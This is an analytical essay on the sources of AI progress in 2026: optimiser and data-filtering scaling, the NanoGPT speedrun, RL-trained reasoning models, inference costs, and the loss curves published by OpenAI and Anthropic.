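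Researchers don't yet agree on whether the advantage of better optimisers grows or shrinks with scale. Wen, Hall and colleagues fitted one scaling law to AdamW and another to Muon, and predicted that Muon would have the higher loss by 7 billion parameters. But the predicted difference is only about 0.002, smaller than the typical error of either fit. The fits also give different values for the irreducible loss (1.81 for Muon and 1.73 for AdamW), although it should depend only on the text. Wen, Dang and colleagues tested a modified Muon at 8 billion parameters, and its final loss was 0.04 below AdamW's. That doesn't refute the prediction for ordinary Muon, but it is a reason not to trust a prediction based on such a small difference.

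Poor tuning can also hide the direction of a trend. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a variant of Muon that adjusts its weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters from growing too large. With a properly tuned baseline, about nine-tenths of the variant's reported gain disappeared. The remainder grew with model size, but that trend is based on three sizes, all below 51 million active parameters.

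Filtering the training text is the best candidate for a gain that shrinks and eventually reverses as computing power grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. They trained models of several sizes on the raw text and on each filtered version, making many passes through the text. For models with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions looked set to stay ahead of the raw text however long training continued. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw text gave better results after enough training. Even adding documents with their words in random order lowered the final loss of a 330-million-parameter model, except at the largest amount, which they had not finished testing.

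The design favours the raw text in one respect. The strictest filter keeps only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so a model that trains on it for a long time sees the same pages repeatedly. These conditions resemble a future in which compute is plentiful and text is scarce, but not most training runs so far. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the raw archive of 240 trillion tokens would start to produce better models than one common filtered version at around 10^30 FLOP, about a thousand times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Filtering should therefore still help today, though the best filter may be looser for a large run than for a small one.

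*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found the same pattern in models trained on images and captions. At the smallest training budget, keeping only the top 10–20% of the data gave the best results. At 20 times that budget, the ranking of the filters reversed.

### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same dataset, so their experiments could not detect gains from better text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) had argued that these gains account for most algorithmic progress. He pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. He credited the difference partly to more data but mainly to data that developers had written or generated for the tasks used to test models. He relied on experience and gave little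 detailed evidence, but he proposed training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute to see where the improvement comes from.

Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public dataset, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. A recipe covered the architecture, optimiser, initial values and learning-rate schedule. They trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, keeping the tokeniser and text length the same, and looked for the best balance of parameters and tokens at each budget. They measured efficiency gains by how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match an older one's benchmark score.

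At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave an efficiency gain of 12.0×, and six years of better models gave 3.7×. On a logarithmic scale, better data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

Multiplying the two gains would give 44×, but the newest recipe and dataset together improved efficiency by only 1.57× a year, or about 15× in all. This is somewhat at odds with Patel and Han's finding that the two sources of improvement hardly interact. They base that finding on a grid of scores in which separate effects for model and data explain 88% of the variation. But the grid has only one training run per combination, so the remaining 12% could be noise or could include a real overlap between the two gains.

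The results also depend on the test. The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because their benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A test of programming could easily have ranked the datasets differently. Patel and Han also expect the real uncertainty about the model recipes to be larger than their error bars, because they tuned little besides the learning rate.

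The experiment tests only part of Millidge's claim. Most of the datasets are different selections from Common Crawl, while Millidge was writing largely about text written by paid experts or generated by other models. Gains from such text may be larger, but some of them will come from training a model on material that resembles the benchmarks used to test it.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research was unimportant. They think it mainly made larger runs possible, rather than saving compute at a given size. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and the chips can spend too much time waiting for data. Many of the best-known changes to model design remove one of these obstacles.

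An example is QK normalisation, which limits the size of the numbers attention compares. Attention passes its scores through an exponential function, so a small difference between two scores becomes a large difference in weight. In a larger model each score sums more terms and varies more, until the results overflow the number format or the loss suddenly jumps. Millidge writes that the technique hardly affects loss in small models but is vital for stable training at large scale. A test at 10^19 FLOP would therefore measure an efficiency gain close to 1×. At frontier scale, the run without it might fail, and then no amount of extra compute would let the old method catch up.

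The data gain may instead shrink as models grow, since the filtering experiments suggest that careful selection helps large models less. If it does, the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 overstates how much data selection matters at the frontier. Patel and Han's largest runs were about ten million times smaller than a large run in 2026, so their result is very weak evidence about the ratio at that scale.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

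A public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun gives a more detailed history of progress on one small model. Contestants race to train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed dataset, using eight H100 chips. Anyone can submit a faster program, and each record comes with its code.

The evaluation group METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which reduced the record time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup. By May 2026 the record was 81.2 seconds, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), in which a contestant describes cutting the last 0.6 seconds after dozens of failed experiments.

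The contestants started from an old design and spent much of the time catching up, which helps explain why their 31-fold improvement in under two years looks far faster than anything Patel and Han found. METR attributes 6.7× to ideas taken directly from existing papers and software, 3.0× to adaptations of existing ideas, and only 1.6× to ideas invented during the competition. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the years since GPT-2 came out in 2019 and gets about 1.6× a year. He estimates that nearly all of the gain came from doing fewer operations, and that better use of the chips added only about 1.1×, partly because the starting program was already well optimised.

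That rate is close to Patel and Han's 1.57×, but partly by coincidence, since their figure includes better data and the speedrun keeps the data fixed. For 2019 to 2023, the speedrun rate would give a total of about 6.8×, compared with 2.85× from Gundlach's own earlier experiments. He suspects that some speedrun tricks work only for this model, and that his experiments missed some real innovations.

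The competition also has a track for a model with 350 million parameters. Gains on that track seem similar to those on the smaller model, if anything slightly weaker, and a test with 1.5 billion parameters gave a similar result. So the speedrun shows no sign of methods that get steadily better with scale. Contestants have no reason to look for them, because a change that helps only in a larger model can't win. Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, has said that some of the winning changes are unlikely to work at larger sizes.

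Still, at least one idea from the speedrun was later used in a large model. Muon came out of the third record, and Moonshot used a modified form of it for Kimi K2. Many of the improvements in nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's cheap replacement for GPT-2, also came from the speedrun, as he explained in a note quoted by Willison (2026).

Gundlach also disputes the claim that most progress comes from improvements in data, citing attempts to reproduce GPT-2. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark with fewer than 30 billion tokens of newer text, while the original probably used about 100 billion. But OpenAI trained GPT-2 with many passes through a small dataset, so much of the saving may come from using fresh text instead of repeated text. Gundlach guesses that better text quality, with the amount of text held fixed, gave a 2–4× improvement.

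Repeated data is less of a problem for Patel and Han, and is unlikely to explain much of their twelvefold gain. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, and their 2019 dataset has about 9 billion. Their choice of benchmarks is a more serious concern, which also applies to Gundlach's comparison.

### If the largest runs stopped growing

If shortages, cost or law kept the largest training runs at 10^26 FLOP, developers would keep the advantage that transformers already give them at that size, but it would stop growing. Further progress would have to come from new methods and better data.

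The small-scale evidence suggests this would be slow. For models of around 10^18 FLOP, Gundlach estimates that efficiency improved about 1.58× a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.1× when training compute grows at its historical rate. Most of the 1.58× gain comes from the one-time switch to transformers. Excluding that switch and better data, he estimates a total gain of 2.85× from 2019 to 2023, or only 1.3× a year.

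These rates matter for proposals to limit the size of training runs. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57× a year, the compute needed for a given capability takes about five years to fall tenfold, versus about two years at 3×. Forethought concludes that a cap on training runs would hold up better than people have assumed, and that there would be less need to also restrict research into new methods.

Slower growth in compute could also make new methods harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method may seem to help only a little, or even do harm, in a small test and prove useful only in a large one. For example, Kaplan's rule and its correction barely differ below about 10^20 FLOP.

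Many useful ideas have not needed large computers. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2. This count gives every innovation equal weight, and the half that needed more compute may include the most valuable. Yet the transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues rank as the most valuable innovation, needed only about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM even in runs of around 10^15 FLOP. One H100 could in principle complete a run of that size in seconds.

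A further objection to predicting a slowdown from small experiments is that they show how fast methods would have improved if everyone had kept training small models. A freeze in 2026 would leave the largest developers at 10^26 FLOP, where they could still discover and use methods that do nothing at 10^19. Patel and Han give this as one reason their yearly rate is about half of Ho and colleagues' 3×. Techniques that stabilise large runs or reduce the computation needed for long texts show little benefit in their tests.

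Forethought argues that scale-dependence could raise or lower a forecast of progress with fixed compute. Past progress at constant compute was slower than people thought, which is a reason to expect less. But if each new scale makes new methods available, progress at small scales is a poor guide to how many methods remain to be found at the current scale. This uncertainty matters most for forecasts in which AI systems take over the research while the supply of chips stays the same. A direct test would compare models trained with recipes from several different years, using at least 10^24 FLOP for each, which is at least 100,000 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs.

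## Are reasoning models a gain in efficiency or more computing?

Most of the evidence so far concerns pretraining. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, get much of their advantage from the RL stage that follows pretraining. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. They came from a new training method, but it also gave developers two more ways to use computation, by running RL during training and by having the model write out long working each time it answers a question.

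### How RL produces long working

This kind of RL needs problems with answers that a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or coding tasks with tests. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, with up to 12,288 tokens of working and 2,048 for the solution. The training program scores each attempt and subtracts the average score of the 16. If correct attempts score 1, wrong ones score 0 and four are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in attempts with positive values more likely and the tokens in attempts with negative values less likely.

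If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works only on a pretrained model that already solves some of the problems some of the time.

The checker tests only the final answer, but the method still encourages long reasoning. A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do more computation on a hard problem only by writing more tokens. It can also use the intermediate results it has written down. Attempts in which the model splits a problem into steps or catches a mistake succeed more often, so training reinforces them. Khatri and colleagues had to cut off reasoning that ran too long, because its length can otherwise grow until training becomes unstable.

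RL provides little information per operation. The model may write 14,000 tokens and receive a single score, whereas in pretraining every token provides a correction. But RL started from a very small share of the budget. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 chip-hours for RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to Khatri and colleagues. They also report that OpenAI's RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI's saw a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

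The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that a developer could scale up RL by a factor of 10 or 100 before doubling the total compute used to train a model. Starting from RL's share of R1-Zero's training compute, the total would double after about a 29-fold increase in RL. Another tenfold increase would make RL by far the largest part of training, so RL can't keep growing for long without greatly increasing total compute.

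### GPT-4o and o3

The clearest example comes from figures that Kaplan published in December 2026, listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The table adds Epoch AI's own scores because, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic calculates its version of the ECI separately and includes internal benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | ECI, Anthropic's version | ECI, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
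| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, a measure that excludes the effect of RL, but their scores differ by 22 points on Anthropic's version and 18 on Epoch AI's. AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that OpenAI keeps secret which of its models share a pretrained model. The identical figures suggest that o1 started from the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, and that o3 started from that model or a very similar one. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to RL. Other fine-tuning and better use of tools may account for some of the rest.

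GPT-4.5 shows the effect of more pretraining over the same period. It had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, according to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Its loss is well below o3's, yet it scores 12 points lower than o3 on Anthropic's version of the index.

On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4.5 scores about 11 points more than the original GPT-4, and o3 scores 18 points more than GPT-4o. If ten times the pretraining compute is worth 11 points, an 18-point gain would take roughly 40 times as much. The true factor could be higher, because two years of better methods also contributed to the 11 points. It could also be quite different, because the estimate extrapolates from only two models and the 90% interval for GPT-4's score is nine points wide.

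Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss, but they score 130, 133 and 140. Epoch AI counts only 3.7 as a reasoning model, so the small gain from 3.5 to 3.6 came from later training without long reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's whole loss series that, except for GPT-4.5, almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

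### The faster trend since 2024

Progress across the industry sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the growth rate of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) almost doubled around April 2024. That is five months before the first reasoning models, but a statistical fit can't date such a change to the month.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding on four measures. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a curve that shoots up towards infinity, and compared how well each predicted later models. On three measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. These measures were:

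- the ECI
- the METR time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time
- an index built from maths tests

The fourth measure was an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted the index best, with no sign of a speed-up. The researchers suggest that developers have not aimed their RL at such restricted conditions. But they had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

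The other three measures are based mainly on maths and programming, where answers are easy to check automatically and RL works best, so they give little evidence about subjects where automatic checking isn't possible.

By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models were improving by 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models. When o1-preview came out, the trend for reasoning models was already about 4.7 points above the earlier trend, equivalent to nine months of progress at the old pace. A single change of method could explain that jump, but not by itself why the faster pace continued until at least June 2026. Something had to keep improving or growing, and the candidates include RL compute, RL methods, the length of the models' reasoning and, in 2026, pretraining as well.

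### What more RL compute achieves

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on the first large study of how performance rises with RL compute. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back. This curve fitted the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after C chip-hours of RL compute. R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling that the share approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the share rises.

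For example, if B is 1, a model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% reaches 40% at C_mid, 56% at ten times C_mid and 59.6% at a hundred times. The last tenfold increase adds less than four percentage points.

Computing the last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The chips that generate attempts and the chips that train the model run different programs, which assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The 32-bit format reduced this mismatch, which disrupts training. Changing the formula that turns scores into updates also raised the ceiling substantially, and batch size affected it too.

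Other choices, including the order of the problems and how the program averages errors and scales scores, mostly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. Letting chips generate new attempts without waiting for each training update to finish also sped up training, mainly by reducing idle time. This saves chip-hours but not necessarily FLOP.

Some methods that looked better in short runs levelled off at lower performance, so small tests can pick the wrong method in RL too. Khatri and colleagues address this by fitting the curve early and extrapolating. For their longest run, they fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours and closely predicted the next 50,000. The extrapolation covered only a doubling of compute, far less than the tenfold increase from o1 to o3.

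The ceiling also applies only to a given model and set of problems. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Better pretraining can therefore reduce the compute that RL needs, so treating the two as separate contributions that add up is misleading.

A successor, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), derives similar curves from a theory of what RL changes. It finds that the reliability of the predictions depends on the training problems and the subject of the test. Its larger question is whether RL teaches a model new ways to reason or makes it more likely to use those it already has.

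Researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 maths problems and compared it with the original. In maths, the trained model usually did better with one attempt per problem, but the original solved more problems when both had 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used fewer distinct strategies per question, an average of 2.66 compared with 3.24 for the original. Training seems to have shifted the model towards strategies that already worked.

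But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, RL raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a strategy missing from the original's 16 answers to the same question in 12.7% of its answers, though 16 answers are too few to show that the original could never have found that strategy.

Even if RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, it can save a lot of computation. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time needs 20 attempts on average, and someone has to recognise the correct one. Raising the success rate to 50% cuts the average to two attempts.

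### Do recent gains depend on ever costlier answers?

Ord thinks much of the recent progress comes from spending more computation on each answer. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* does report that the company increased both RL compute and reasoning at inference by another order of magnitude. Relying on more inference would be a problem for developers, because they can spread the one-time cost of training over all their users but must pay for inference with every answer. If each answer costs 10 or 100 times as much, having more customers does not lower that cost.

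Ord estimates that RL needs about 10,000 times as much compute to achieve what 100 times as much inference compute achieves, but this figure deserves little weight. Epoch AI objects that he took it mainly from OpenAI's charts for o1, which have no numbers on the compute axis, and that RL methods keep improving, as gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) reports.

Ord asks whether the cost of running AI agents grows faster than the length of the tasks they complete. If agents complete tasks three times as long each year at three times the cost, they stay as competitive with people as before. If the cost grows faster, each new record for task length is less useful economically.

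Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the same distinction in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* but expects a more favourable answer. It argues that higher spending should count as inference scaling only if it rises as a share of what a human would cost for the same task, so an agent that spends twice as much on a job twice as long is just doing more work. The article illustrates this with made-up data and allows for exceptions, such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

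Redwood Research later published an analysis of METR's data that compared the cost of each successful attempt by a model with the cost of paying a person for the same task. It estimated the model's cost from the number of tokens and their list price. For tasks near the limit of what each model could do, the model typically cost about 3% as much as the person, and this share did not rise from one model to the next. The time horizon still doubled about every three months when the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price.

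Ord had reached the opposite conclusion from the same organisation's data by dividing the budget a model needs to reach its best time horizon by the length of that horizon. According to Redwood Research, this inflates the cost, because a model needs the large budget only for a few very long tasks. GPT-5 typically cost $1.29 on tasks of one to two hours, while Ord's method implies more than $10.

Redwood Research's measure is better for judging whether agents are affordable. It has its own bias, since models may succeed mostly on cheap tasks, though including failures did not produce a rising trend. It also measures dollars, so if the price of a token falls, a model can write more tokens for the same 3%. The result therefore does not rule out a large increase in computation per task.

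The cost of using frontier models can also rise while the cost of a fixed level of performance falls. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, find that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models, while the price of any given score fell very fast. Epoch AI makes a similar argument in reply to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, citing distillation as one reason for falling costs. If prices fall 5–10× a year, an answer that costs ten times too much today becomes affordable in 12 to 17 months. So expensive reasoning probably delays the wide use of a new ability more than it prevents it.

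### How to count the gain

Training compute should include reinforcement learning, along with the computation used to generate the attempts the model learns from. Inference compute should be reported separately, because a model that spends ten times as long reasoning uses more computing even if its training used no more. The efficiency gain is the difference in performance between two models with the same training compute and the same compute per answer.

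By that standard, GPT-4o and o3 are a poor pair for measuring efficiency. On Anthropic's version of the index, 15.5 of the 22 points came with the step from GPT-4o to o1, when OpenAI introduced the method. The other 6.5 came with o3, which used about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and did about ten times as much reasoning. The gain from o1 therefore seems to come mostly from a better method, and the gain from o3 largely from more computing. This division is rough, because o1 already used more inference compute than GPT-4o and OpenAI improved its methods between o1 and o3.

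Some of the gain can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of compute. With the less precise last layer, Khatri and colleagues' model had a ceiling of 52%, so no amount of extra RL would have brought it to 55%. The improved version can reach 55%, so the ratio of the two compute requirements would imply an infinite efficiency gain. For such changes, it makes more sense to report the old and new ceilings than a yearly multiplier.

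## What do the labs' own training records show?

Leading labs rarely publish the loss or training compute of their models, so most of the evidence has come from outside estimates and small experiments. But Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures on 22 November 2026, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's on 4 December. Anthropic also said roughly how much compute its models take to train.

### OpenAI's loss series

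OpenAI measured how well its base models, which have been pretrained but not trained with RL, predict the same held-out sample of its own code. The models run from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model from November 2026. In the table, the figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the later ones come from 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

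| Model | Date | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that came next. It rose by only eleven percentage points in four years, but Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would reach that range in early 2027.

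Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR fitted two connected straight lines to the series. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Between February and November the second line drops by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. Other fits give a fourfold to tenfold speed-up, according to Techkoll's Swedish article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

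The fit leaves out the internal model, whose loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's. That difference equals a little over two months of progress at the new rate, which is about the gap we would expect if OpenAI finishes pretraining a model a couple of months before releasing it.

The sevenfold figure compares 2026 with an unusually slow period. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, and the 2026 rate is roughly four times that.

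### What could explain the drop in 2026?

At least six explanations are in circulation. Several could be true at once, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Much larger runs | Old and new models fall on one curve when plotted against compute | Pretraining compute for each model |
| Better methods | New models have a lower loss than old ones at equal compute | The same, plus old and new recipes run on one budget |
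| Two years of research released together | A large drop, then a return to a slower pace | When OpenAI found each method, and its losses in 2027 |
| AI help with the research | Faster and faster drops as agents improve, at several labs | Records of who or what found each method |
| A new tokenizer | A single jump at each switch | Loss per byte of text instead of per token |
| A small or unrepresentative test set | A much smaller drop on other text | Loss on several large datasets |

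OpenAI has not released the training compute for each model, the single figure that would do most to settle the question. Comparing GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 still gives a rough idea of how much extra compute lowers loss. GPT-4.5 had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and its loss was about 0.034 lower. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is another 0.115 lower. If every tenfold increase in compute lowered loss by 0.034, compute would have had to grow about 2,400-fold to produce that drop alone, and under the scaling law each further increase should lower it by less.

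No estimate of OpenAI's training runs shows nearly that much growth, not even the one for GPT-6 Astra (about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP), which came out two months before GPT-6.2 Astra.

However, the calculation could be wrong because OpenAI switched tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it can cover the same text with fewer tokens. Each token then holds more information and is harder to predict, so an equally good model gets a higher loss per token.

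If the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code and GPT-4.5 used it too, GPT-4.5's loss would be 0.832 measured in the old tokens. The gain from ten times the compute would then be 0.078 instead of 0.034, and the remaining drop to GPT-6.2 Astra would take about 25 times the compute instead of 2,400 times.

Even 25 times as much compute is probably too high. If GPT-6.2 Astra took about as much compute as GPT-6 Astra, a 25-fold difference would imply less than 4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5. That is a hundredth of the outside estimate that Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5. Their estimate looks too high, but probably not by a factor of a hundred. So larger runs can explain part of the drop, and better methods or data very likely explain a good deal of it.

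The tokenizer could also have made progress before 2026 look slower than it was, which would exaggerate the break. It explains the fall in loss during 2026 much less well. For a change of tokenizer alone to lower the loss from 0.876 to 0.761, OpenAI would have had to adopt one that splits the same code into 15% more tokens. A single switch would have lowered the loss all at once, but it kept falling from GPT-5.3 in February to the internal model in November.

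### Held-back research, AI help and the test set

LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks METR's analysis should have started from a more ordinary explanation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before that, then fixed the problems, applied everything it had learned in the meantime and used its backlog of chips for one or more larger runs. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough time for a very large run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three to four months.

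This explanation does not require invention to have sped up, and it fits the flat years before 2026 well. But a single release of saved-up methods does not explain the whole drop. GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, still had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so most of the drop came later that year. gw's larger runs might explain that later drop, but then the explanation again depends on compute figures that nobody outside OpenAI has.

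Consecutive models may also be less independent than they appear in the chart. Another LessWrong commenter, Vladimir Nesov, suspects that both labs keep training a base model and release it at several stages. Some points in the series would then differ mainly in how long the base model had been trained, and the relevant compute figure would be the running total for each base model.

OpenAI has some evidence that AI agents helped with the research. According to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and its coding agent, Codex, contributed to findings about pretraining. AI help may have added to the later drops, but it is unlikely to have started the steep fall, which began in February. Agents probably still failed at more than three-quarters of such tasks then,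 and OpenAI must have chosen the methods for a February model some months earlier.

METR looked for the same effect at Anthropic and estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing 1.9 times as fast as the historical trend. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

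The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), offers an explanation for the faster rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores that involves no AI help. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have scaled up RL for reasoning about a year after OpenAI. That would explain the faster rise in its scores but not a faster fall in loss, which RL does not affect.

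The last possible explanation is the test set, which OpenAI acknowledges is small. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Random error seems unlikely to produce this trend, because every model is tested on the same text and an odd sample would affect them all in much the same way. Bias is a stronger objection, since developers have been training models with more focus on code, which could lower loss on code without an equal gain elsewhere. Raschka lists choosing how much code to include among the unglamorous work that may still bring gains.

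Some evidence suggests that any bias is not large. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov of the research group Aether measured the losses of open-weight base models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of results correlated strongly. OpenAI's models could still be an exception, and publishing their losses on a few other datasets would be an easy way to check.

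Delayed research and larger runs together seem to best explain the drop, with the tokenizer exaggerating the contrast. Even without compute figures, the 2027 losses will help show whether OpenAI was only catching up. If it was, the decline in loss should slow towards the long-run average of about 0.04 a year.

### Why benchmark scores did not speed up as well

Benchmark scores did not show the jump that might be expected if base models suddenly improved several times faster. The best ECI scores in Epoch AI's list rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December and 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year in both periods. These scores stop a month after the break in loss and have error margins of two or three points, but METR also finds no break at the corresponding time in the ECI or in its own capability index.

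On 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. According to Techkoll, their explanation is that models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens. Loss measures how well a model makes one prediction at a time, while a reasoning model's benchmark score also depends on how well it uses a long chain of reasoning.

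The balance between the two skills has changed over time in OpenAI's models. From GPT-4o to o3, the models became much better at using long outputs, while loss barely changed. In 2026, loss fell quickly. If the use of long outputs improved more slowly than before, the sum of the two skills could have kept rising in a straight line.

This idea requires one kind of progress to slow down by about as much as the other sped up, which is a bit of a coincidence, though less so if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from RL to pretraining. OpenAI or METR could test the idea by limiting answers to a few tokens. If it is right, scores should then show a clear break in 2026. There is already some evidence for this. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that its models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls.

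Ivanov estimated how much progress is not reflected in loss. He predicted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using each model's release date and the loss of its base model, adjusted for differences in tokenizers. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year, so loss did not capture about half of the progress (52%). The sample is small, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

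### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic's figures go back to its first Claude model. Three of them belong to internal models that it has not released. The index in the last column is Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

| Model | Date | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
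| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
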